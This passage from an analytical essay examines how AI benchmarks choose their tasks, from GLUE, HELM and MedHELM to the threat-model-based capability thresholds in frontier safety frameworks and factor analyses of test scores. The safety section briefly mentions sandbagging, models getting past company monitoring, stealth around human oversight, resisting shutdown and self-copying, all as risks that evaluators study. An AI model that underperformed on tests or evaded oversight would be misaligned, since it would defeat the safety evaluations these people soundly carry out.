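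The best model scores only 12% on GDPx, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Different models lead in different domains. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware and trading, GPT-6 Astra in self-improvement and materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and, narrowly, in software. Finance and law don't yet distinguish between models, since nearly every model scores zero. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the scores partly reflect safety filters that block some requests, so a low score can mean that a model refused a task it could have done. For that reason, Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without these three domains.

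Kan and colleagues have a commercial interest in the argument. SemiAnalysis published it in a post for paying subscribers and built the benchmark with 14 data partners. The post credits recent progress in specialised benchmarks to start-ups that make training environments for AI. Such companies stand to gain if developers decide that expert-made tasks in lucrative fields matter most. The argument may still be right, but its prediction about where revenue will come from also helps to sell these tasks, so readers should want independent evidence for it.

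Patwardhan and colleagues had already argued for the opposite approach when they listed "representative breadth" among GDPval's advantages. They wanted tasks from areas where people hardly use AI yet, as well as from those where adoption is high. If a list covers only the sectors where someone expects AI to succeed, evaluators can't use it to find out that the expectation was wrong. They also can't use it to tell a government or a trade union how much of ordinary office work a system can do.

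Suppose that an AI model handles 90% of routine accounting tasks and 5% of the hardest audits, which make up 2% of the work. It would score 5% on a test of hard audits and 88.3% on a test representative of all the work. If a new model handles 25% of the hard audits and does no better on the rest, its score on the hard test is five times higher, but its score on the representative test is only 88.7%, a difference too small to detect reliably with a few hundred tasks. The hard test is clearly better for comparing this month's best models, but its score is close to useless for estimating how much of an accountant's work a system could take over, because it gives almost no information about the other 98%.

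The argument for representative sampling only partly supports GDPval, because its tasks aren't a random sample of the work people do. Professionals wrote them under rules that exclude conversation, tacit knowledge and anything they couldn't put in a file, and every occupation gets the same number of tasks regardless of its size. GPT-5.4's 83% therefore measures performance on written assignments that resemble office work, and an employer who read it as the share of jobs or hours that a model could replace would be badly misled.

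## Lists compiled by researchers and professional experts

Researchers compiled most of the best-known benchmarks for language models from tasks already studied in their field, without using wage statistics or usage logs. More recently, some have asked doctors to correct the list of tasks. To compile a list, researchers can collect existing datasets, invite anyone to submit a task, or lay out a grid of possible tests and choose from it.

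### Collecting what exists

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine language-understanding tasks built on existing datasets. In one task, a system decides whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is favourable, and in several others whether one sentence follows from another. Some tasks come with little training data, to favour models that carry linguistic knowledge from one task to another.

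Reusing datasets gives a designer labelled answers, an established scoring rule and earlier results for comparison. But coverage then depends on what other people happened to build. In all nine GLUE tasks, the model labels or rates a sentence or a pair of sentences, so a model could rank first without being able to write a sentence.

Models overtook GLUE's human baseline within about a year. Its successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), issued a public call for tasks to language researchers and received about 30 proposals. Each task had to test understanding of English texts, have a simple format and carry a licence that allowed research use. It also had to be too hard for existing systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. SuperGLUE excluded tasks that need specialised knowledge, such as reading a patient's notes. Many proposals failed because of their licences, complicated formats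 or too little room for improvement. The final list had eight tasks, including two from GLUE.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating such collections as measures of general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After a few rooms of oddly sorted objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

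They first observe that every dataset is specific, because somebody collected it at a certain time, from certain people, for some purpose. Combining nine of them produces a larger collection that is still specific, not a sample of language understanding as a whole. Compilers also tend to choose datasets that are available and easy to score. When other researchers then read a rising score as progress towards general intelligence, they assume the benchmark has construct validity, which nobody has shown.

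The charge that tasks were chosen for convenience is more damaging than the charge that a collection is finite. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults estimates a country's opinion to within about three percentage points, whether the country has five million people or 300 million, because the pollster knows which population the sample should represent and picks from it at random. GLUE's designers had no list of all language tasks and didn't choose at random, so no margin of error can be calculated for generalizing from its nine tasks to "understanding". SuperGLUE's selection rules partly support the charge of convenience, since they consider a dataset's licence, and a licence that lets researchers share a dataset doesn't make the task important.

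### An open call

The organisers of BIG-bench, many of them at Google, let anyone contribute tasks to try to avoid the narrowness of a small committee. They asked for tasks that they expected to be beyond the language models of the time. Contributors submitted these through a public code repository, where others reviewed them. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes 204 tasks from some 450 authors at 132 institutions, although Uuk and colleagues counted 213 tasks. One task is to find a checkmate in one move, and another is to guess a film from a row of emojis.

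An open call produces a wider variety of tasks than any single laboratory would think of, and reviewers can check that each task runs and has a sensible scoring rule. But the mix still depends on who answers. Contributors were mostly people who follow language-model research, and they sent in tasks that interested them and fitted into a small file. They could prepare a chess puzzle in an afternoon, but a test of booking travel would need a simulated website. The call also favoured tasks that models would fail, so contributors had little reason to send in the ordinary requests that make up most use. Nobody can tell which tasks are missing, because there is no statement of what the 204 tasks should cover.

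### HELM's grid

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models described the range of possible tests before choosing any for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Each *scenario* combines a task, a domain and a language. The domain specifies the kind of text, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. One example is answering questions about doctors' present-day clinical notes in English, and another is detecting toxic content in Egyptian tweets in Arabic.

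"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" starts from the standard tasks in each track of ACL 2022, a leading conference on language processing. It excludes tasks that English text-only models couldn't reasonably do, such as translation and describing pictures. From the rest, its researchers kept those they judged users deal with directly: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and a mixed group of other text classification tasks.

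These six tasks became 16 core scenarios, and another 26 scenarios target particular skills and risks. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models on them under the same conditions. They also measured seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency, for as many core scenarios as they could, covering 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and quality. Before this study, a model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios on average, and some prominent models had no dataset in common.

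HELM covers only a small share of the possible combinations of task, domain (kind of text) and language. Liang and colleagues aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately because datasets, labour and computing were limited. Six tasks, ten domains and five languages, for example, make 300 combinations. Ten well-chosen scenarios can include every task, domain and language at least once while leaving 290 of those combinations untested. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss important combinations, such as toxicity detection in texts by marginalised groups.

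They published the gaps as a discussion of each part of the scheme, without marking individual cells.

| Part of the scheme | Missing from HELM in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Task | turning data into text; advertising copy; writing emails and stories |
| Kind of text | medical, financial, educational and customer-service texts |
| Time | tests of up-to-date knowledge; historical and ancient texts |
| People | differences by age and social class; non-native speakers; caste in India |
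| Language | everything except English |
| Skills tested separately | planning; understanding language in its social context |

By this account, both of their own examples are empty cells, since HELM had no clinical texts and no Arabic. HELM also has gaps that Liang and colleagues don't mention. For example, their table of conference tasks includes "task-oriented dialogue", meaning conversation that gets something done, such as arranging a trip. This task is plainly user-facing, but it is neither among the six they chose nor in their discussion of missing tasks.

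### From 42 scenarios to five

HELM's later leaderboards are much smaller. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) kept a few question-answering and mathematics datasets and added medical licensing questions and translation, filling two of the earlier gaps. Like the original HELM, it used only five of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to save effort.

HELM Capabilities followed in March 2025 with five scenarios (release notes copied in ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of helm*). CRFM picked one existing dataset for each of five capabilities: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA for reasoning, IFEval for following instructions, WildBench for dialogue and Omni-MATH for mathematics. According to its announcement, CRFM considered whether leading models had already saturated a dataset, how recent it was and its quality.

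Those are good reasons for preferring one mathematics test to another, but they don't explain why these five capabilities should represent the rest. The new list also lacks the old one's axes, such as language and kind of text. In 2022, a company that answers customers' emails in Spanish could see that HELM covered neither Spanish nor that kind of writing. It couldn't see such a gap from a list of five capabilities. The one real gain in coverage came from WildBench, which takes its tasks from real conversations with chatbots and so includes some of the everyday writing that HELM had lacked.

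Stanford CRFM addressed other gaps with separate leaderboards. One of these, *HELM Arabic* (2025), uses seven established benchmarks. Three consist of exam questions, and one of those three was translated from English. CRFM produced the leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose model ranked first. A programming error in the first version removed the passages that some questions in two of the benchmarks were about. CRFM corrected the error in 2026.

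Further gaps in HELM will probably stay open. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. Liang and colleagues had intended HELM to be a "living benchmark" that would keep growing.

### What a declared gap is worth

Liang and colleagues' approach is the best available reply to Raji and colleagues. When a benchmark is a chosen part of a published scheme, anything in the scheme but not in the benchmark is a known omission. A hospital that consulted HELM in 2022 could learn from the paper that the results gave no direct evidence about clinical texts, whereas the GLUE paper contained no comparable warning.

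The reply answers the charge that compilers present a convenient selection as if it were general. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the selection was convenient, because the grid's rows came from the programme of a research conference. Such a grid can omit whole kinds of activity, with no empty cell to show that they are missing. HELM's scheme, for instance, had no row for operating a computer through several steps, which is now one of the main uses of AI agents. Liang and colleagues concede that nobody can imagine the full range of tasks until the technology that makes them possible exists.

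Declaring a gap in coverage does not help someone who sees only the ranking. Overall, HELM concedes most of what Raji and colleagues wanted, because it replaces a claim about general ability with a narrower claim about six tasks in English, which the evidence can support.

### How doctors corrected a list of medical tasks

People who do the work might compile a better list of tasks. MedHELM, a project of Stanford's medical school and CRFM that runs on HELM's software, is the fullest attempt so far. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace the usual medical tests because 64% of evaluations in health care concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records.

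The team started with a set of tasks from an earlier review of studies on language models in medicine and reorganised them with the help of one clinician. The draft had 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories. For example, the task "generate differential diagnoses" belongs to the subcategory "supporting diagnostic decisions" in the category "clinical decision support".

Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties took a survey of about half an hour. They sorted the 21 subcategories into the five categories, and 96.7% of their placements matched the team's. They rated the draft's coverage of routine medical tasks 4.21 out of 5 on average and wrote 107 comments. The team used the comments to revise the definitions and extend the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

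The sorting result shows that the categories are clear, which helps when filing a new benchmark, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. Doctors could sort every subcategory correctly even if half of medicine were missing, and putting "documenting patient visits" under documentation takes little medical knowledge. The comments are better evidence about completeness. They led the team to add 23 tasks, enlarging the list by almost a quarter even though the draft had scored 4.21 out of 5. Both published figures describe the draft, and no rating exists for the final list.

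The list also depends on which experts are consulted. The preprint of Bedi, Cui and colleagues' *MedHELM* (2025) reports that 26 of the 29 experts worked at Stanford. All were physicians, although the taxonomy assigns much of the work to others, including nurses, scribes, office staff and billing specialists. A radiologist may not know whether the list of billing tasks is complete.

### Matching benchmarks to the list

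For each subcategory, the team looked for an existing benchmark. Where it found only unprocessed medical data, it wrote a standard prompt and a scoring rule for the data. Where it found neither, it made a new dataset, mostly from private patient records. The final suite has 37 benchmarks. The table gives the range of scores across nine models from 2024 and early 2025. These ranges are useful for comparing categories but of little use for judging current systems.

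| Category | Subcategories | Existing | Adapted | New | Scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical notes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Medical research | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.53–0.63 |

The administration category had only one usable benchmark, on assigning billing codes, and it was the category in which models did worst. Without the taxonomy, the team might never have looked there. A language researcher would also be unlikely to invent some of the new tests on patient communication. In one, the model identifies information in a teenager's record that the clinic should keep from the parents. In another, it determines whether someone other than the patient wrote a message.

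Bedi and colleagues say the suite covers the whole taxonomy, by which they mean that every subcategory has at least one benchmark. Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have exactly one, and 37 benchmarks are too few to cover 121 tasks adequately. Three of the five administrative benchmarks concern referring patients to a clinic or a specialist service. Going by their descriptions, none of the five tests whether a model can draw up a month of hospital shifts, yet one of them is the only benchmark for the subcategory "scheduling resources and staff".

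Convenience again influenced the choice of benchmarks at this stage. The published version has two benchmarks that the preprint's suite lacked, MedQA and MedMCQA. Both consist of exam questions and were added to clinical decision support, which already had the most benchmarks.

The MedHELM team's evidence that a medical list gives a buyer new information is weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. But the medical percentiles match ranks among the nine models tested (four ninths is 44%), while the general ones don't and presumably come from a larger or different group. A model can therefore drop many percentile points just because it is compared with stronger rivals.

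The experts agreed much less on the quality of answers than on how to sort the tasks. When 20 clinicians rated 56 model responses, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel of three language models agreed with the clinicians slightly better, at 0.47, although the preprint gives that figure an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.69.

### Listing what people get out of it

Under one of MedHELM's rules, Bedi and colleagues classify the benchmark MedAlign as decision support, because it includes requests to summarise a patient's record and doctors use these summaries to choose a treatment. Language researchers would normally classify it as summarisation.

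The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same idea to all uses of AI. Its *AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024) lists 16 activities by the outcome a person wants from working with an AI system, whatever the technique or field. They include content creation, content synthesis, information retrieval, detection, monitoring, recommendation, personalisation and decision making.

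HELM's six core tasks fall under only about three of NIST's headings. Question answering and information retrieval are ways of finding information, summarisation is content synthesis, and sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and most other text classification are forms of detection. A designer who started from NIST's list would merge some of the classification datasets and look for tests of monitoring, recommendation and decision making, which HELM's core scenarios did not cover.

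The measure of success would also change. Research datasets score the system's output, but a test of decision making would score the decision the person reaches. Suppose a model names the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, but doctors mostly ignore its advice, so their accuracy rises only from 80% to 81% when they use it. The model would score 90% on a dataset, while a test of the activity would show a gain of one percentage point. Such tests are slow and expensive because they need human participants, which is probably one reason why suites built from datasets include so few of them.

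The 16 activities are too broad to serve as a test plan. "Recommendation" includes suggesting a hotel and suggesting a course of chemotherapy, and good performance on one is almost no evidence of good performance on the other. NIST has since run a pilot evaluation of language models and concluded that it needs concrete scenarios for each sector. In *NIST AI Use Scenarios Library*, Choong and Greene ask government, industry, academia and civil society to help supply them.

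## Lists taken from the harms to be ruled out

NIST's list starts from outcomes people want, while safety teams at AI companies start from outcomes they want to prevent, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. They then work back to the tasks a model would have to do to help cause those outcomes. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for such risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies commonly set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards.

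### From a harm to a set of tasks

Security specialists call a description of how a harm could come about a *threat model*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths from an AI model to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff develop or adopt evaluations that track such capabilities.

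For cybersecurity, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Name the harm: attackers with little skill disable the computers of many hospitals.
2. Describe the path: they choose targets, find a weakness, break in, and stay unnoticed long enough to do damage.
3. Find the steps at which help from an AI model would change the outcome.
4. Write tasks for those steps, using computer networks built for the test.

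The third step shortens the list. Suppose the attackers' chances of completing the four parts of the path are 90%, 10%, 80% and 90%. They complete all four about 6.5% of the time. A model that increases the second chance, of finding weaknesses, from 10% to 50% raises the total to about 32%. A model that increases the chance of choosing targets successfully from 90% to 100% raises the total only to 7.2%. The designer should therefore write many tasks about finding weaknesses and hardly any about choosing targets. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity follows this reasoning, since a model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

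The relevant measure is *uplift*, the companies' term for how much the model adds to what attackers could do without it. The companies use different baselines, and a later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous. OpenAI compares help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind assumes a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

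### Why a short list can be enough

A company that wants to rule out a particular attack doesn't need to know how well its model does unrelated tasks, such as booking flights. If the attack includes a step that neither the attackers nor the model can complete, the model's skill at every other step makes no difference. A few good tasks that test that step can then be more informative than a thousand sampled from the whole economy.

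A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a harmful capability only if the evaluators tried as hard as an attacker would to make it succeed. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. It also studies *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use.

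OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove that it has. If a model scores above a preset level on the automated tests, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can request slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts.

The choice of harms is narrow as well. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

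- *plausible*: someone can identify a causal path to the harm;
- *measurable*: evaluations can closely track the potential for it;
- *severe*: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- *net new*: nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost without advanced AI;
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

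The harm from a model that gives one patient at a time the wrong dose of a medicine would not meet several of these criteria. OpenAI deals with lesser harms through other policies, so a model below every threshold may still be unsafe for ordinary use.

### Which harms the companies and the EU list

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released a voluntary code on 10 July 2025 to help them comply. The safety chapter of this code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to these providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), they must look for risks through a structured process and always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control,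 cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for their legal duties, while Google DeepMind has one framework. OpenAI (2026) announced its legal-duties document in May 2026 and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic wrote its document for a California law that took effect in January 2026.

| Risk area | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
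|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | both documents | both documents | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | yes | legal document; a research topic in the voluntary one | legal document | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | both documents | legal document | yes |
| Loss of control | yes | legal document; partly a research topic in the voluntary one | both documents | yes, combined with AI research |
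| Automated AI research | no separate heading | voluntary document; part of loss of control in the legal one | voluntary document | yes |
| Harmful manipulation | yes | legal document, as exploratory | not named | yes, as exploratory |

Only chemical and biological weapons are a main category in every document. Cyberattacks and loss of control appear in at least one document from each company. The documents overlap partly because OpenAI wrote its legal document to meet the EU Code.

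Some of the differences probably come from how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's legal document includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet the law that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would require developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the other three as biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research.

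Two companies can also list the same risk and need different tasks. For AI research, OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant. Anthropic sets its threshold at replacing all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. An evaluator could test for the assistant with self-contained programming jobs, but testing for the replacement would also require tasks in which the model chooses which experiments are worth running.

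### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It argued that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. It kept a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, said it would continue to investigate influence operations, and backed state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content.

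Experts disagreed about the revision, which also changed OpenAI's rules for releasing risky models. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised its clearer categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that copy themselves. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

Other organisations chose to include manipulation. The EU Code did so three months later, and Google DeepMind added it in September. A company representative told Axios that the new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning. It expects such harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it argues against very costly security measures, but it still tests for the capability.

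The disagreement is mainly about what counts as severe. A manipulated election could change who governs a country and still not meet OpenAI's criterion, because it might cause no deaths and no damage measurable in dollars. People who consider such manipulation a severe harm have good reason to reject the criterion, even if OpenAI applied it well.

Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's legal document, but without the three levels that the other risks have. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can reveal a network of fake accounts, which a test of single conversations can't. But monitoring can't show before release that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, as a test could.

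### Why AI research may be several families

In the threat model for AI research, AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, and new capabilities may then appear faster than people can test them or build safeguards. A single task family called "AI research" may be too broad, because this work includes very different jobs.

An agent might succeed at 80% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 30% of tasks in writing serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A single success rate for AI research would describe neither type of work well.

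How much the difference matters depends on the threshold. Suppose a project needs one task of each type and the agent gets no help. If the two results are independent, the agent completes both tasks 24% of the time, although its average success rate is 55%. For full automation, the necessary type of work the agent does worst matters most, and an average can hide it.

An assistant, by contrast, can save time even if people have to do the tasks it fails. In a 100-hour project with 40 hours of monitoring and 10 hours of serving code, an assistant with these success rates would save about 35 hours, assuming that failed attempts save nothing and checking takes no time. With 10 hours of monitoring and 40 of serving code, it would save about 20 hours. Evaluators therefore need a separate score for each type of work and an estimate of how much time researchers spend on it.

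If a company based these scores on the tasks its researchers choose to give an agent, the scores would have the same bias as usage logs, since researchers may keep the work they expect the agent to get wrong. That work may be what still limits the speed of research, so someone using the scores for a threat model would want to know which tasks the researchers kept.

### Missing paths and convenient tasks

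A list built from threat models can only include paths to harm that somebody thought of, and showing that a model can't help with five of them tells evaluators very little about a sixth. Two abilities may also be dangerous only together. OpenAI warns that a model that can both attack computer systems and act alone for a long time might get past the company's monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Testing the two abilities separately could miss this danger.

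One remedy is to search without a fixed list. The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU Code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and the limits of a model's capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This lets them use new evidence as soon as they have it, but makes results harder to compare across models.

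Even when everyone foresees a path to harm, evaluators may test what is easy to score. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies for its thresholds, and readers can't easily judge how good these proxies are. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that one framework did not clearly map its "High" and "Critical" thresholds to specific tests. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI criticises Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth, a model's ability to get around human oversight, because it isn't clear which evaluations would decide whether a model had reached it.

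A developer can drop a harm from its main list because the harm is hard to measure. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. These barriers are a better reason to think the risk is low, since the lack of a good test only leaves the risk unknown.

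Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It says this field probably suits current systems, is "more tractable to assess", and could by itself speed up all the other threats. The last reason concerns the harm directly, but an evaluator could still choose only AI research tasks that a script can check, such as programming. METR's tests of judgement suggest that models do worse on work that a script can't score. A list of script-checked tasks could therefore overstate how close a model is to replacing a research team. It could also miss a model that fails those tasks but gives researchers excellent advice.

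For AI research, companies can also measure the outcome, because they use the models themselves. Google DeepMind may draw on evidence of how much its own work has sped up, and part of Anthropic's threshold is the observed or expected pace of progress. Anthropic has found this difficult to define and revised the definition twice between April and July 2026. Under the latest version, if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it equally, the pace would stay the same and the model would not cross the threshold.

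## Finding families in the pattern of test scores

Evaluators can also give many AI systems many tests and see which scores rise and fall together. If the systems that are better at booking flights are also better at handling returned purchases, the two tests may measure the same thing, and the list would then need only one family for both. Psychologists worked out their list of human abilities from people's test scores in much the same way. Using scores from AI systems avoids assuming that their abilities fall into the same groups as people's.

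### From a table of scores to a number of families

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each system and a column for each test, rescales every column to a variance of 1, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Suppose there are four tests in two pairs, with these correlations:

| | Booking trips | Returning purchases | Summarising contracts | Answering questions on contracts |
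|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking trips | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Returning purchases | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Summarising contracts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Answering questions on contracts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

*Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between systems. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variance. Here the first component adds half of each score and has a variance of 3.1. The second, which must be uncorrelated with the first, adds half of each errand score and subtracts half of each contract score. Its variance is 0.7. Two more components contrast the tests within each pair and have variances of 0.1 each. These variances are the *eigenvalues* of the correlation table. They add up to 4, because each test contributes 1, so the first component accounts for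 77.5% of the variance and the first two for 95%.

A common rule keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1, which carry more variance than a single test. That rule gives one family here, while keeping enough components to account for 95% of the variance gives two. Horn's *parallel analysis*, a stricter method, keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds those from random tables of the same size. Four unrelated tests produce a second eigenvalue of about 1 or slightly more, so parallel analysis also keeps one component. Yet with several hundred systems, the gap between 0.9 and 0.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The first component takes up so much of the variance that a real second one falls below the threshold.

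Factor analysis handles this example better. A component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each, while a factor represents only the shared part, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) prefers factors for questions of validity. Two factors reproduce the whole table if each test has a loading of 0.95 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.67. The best-fitting single factor predicts a correlation of 0.7 between any two tests, which is too low within the pairs and too high across them.

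Whether to list one family or two depends on what the list is for. A score on booking trips accounts for 81% of the variance in returning purchases (0.9²), but only 36% of the variance in summarising contracts (0.6²). Someone ranking systems for mixed office use loses little by averaging all four tests, but a buyer choosing a travel assistant learns much less from the contract tests than from the other two.

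### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to HELM's results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. All three studies predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

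| Study | Models | Tests | What emerged | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | comprehension, language modelling, reasoning | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | a general factor, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | general capability, reasoning, programming | nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |

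The factors from the HELM data do not match HELM's own categories. Judging film reviews, summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage are separate tasks in HELM, but all three loaded on comprehension. Training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, which is a good reason to keep those two families separate. With only 29 models, though, the three factors fitted the data badly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit for which analysts usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, found much the same factors.

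Based on the human model, Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialised knowledge. Their four-factor model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly, as in the four-test example. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one that combined reading with knowledge. Because they adjusted this final model to the same data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

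The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test collections that are too narrow. The language-modelling factor supports this explanation. It consists of the four HELM tasks, out of 27, that test language modelling, mostly by measuring how well a model predicts the next word. The other two studies included no such tests, so they couldn't have found this factor.

Ruan and colleagues' result is the most useful one for someone designing a list of task families. They fitted their model to systems weaker than GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4's scores on simple tests to predict accurately how it would perform as an agent. Programming ability mattered most. Scores on a few ordinary tests therefore helped predict performance on a family of tasks that looks quite different.

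### Reasoning models and agents

One dimension still dominates the scores of newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions capture most of the structure in a table of public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is enough for a program, BenchPress, to fill in many of the missing scores. The paper treats the two dimensions as a property of the current data, which newer models could change.

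Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor is weakening. The data cover 39 models up to the end of 2025, of which 19 have scores on all five main tests. Across those 19, the first component explains 90% of the variance. On four of the tests, its share was 92% among the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the seven from the next six months, and 64% among the four released after reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few for parallel analysis, and in the groups large enough to test, the analysis did not confirm a second component. The decline is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires far more data.

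Krakauer also subtracts the general component and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. Krakauer interprets these correlations as trade-offs, where models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. When all tests have similar weights on the first component, each model's remainders add up to about zero, so with five tests their correlations must average about −0.25. In the four-test example, subtracting the first component changes the correlation between errands and contracts from 0.6 to −0.78, even though systems that do well on one still tend to do well on the other.

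Test scores do not always have one dominant factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor explains only 47% of the variance, while three explain 77%. One of the three is how readily a model refuses requests, with tests of refusing harmful requests at one end and a test that penalises refusing harmless ones at the other. Building a better model can raise every capability score at once, but making a model refuse more readily improves some safety scores and lowers others.

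### One number per model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarises each model's results in a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

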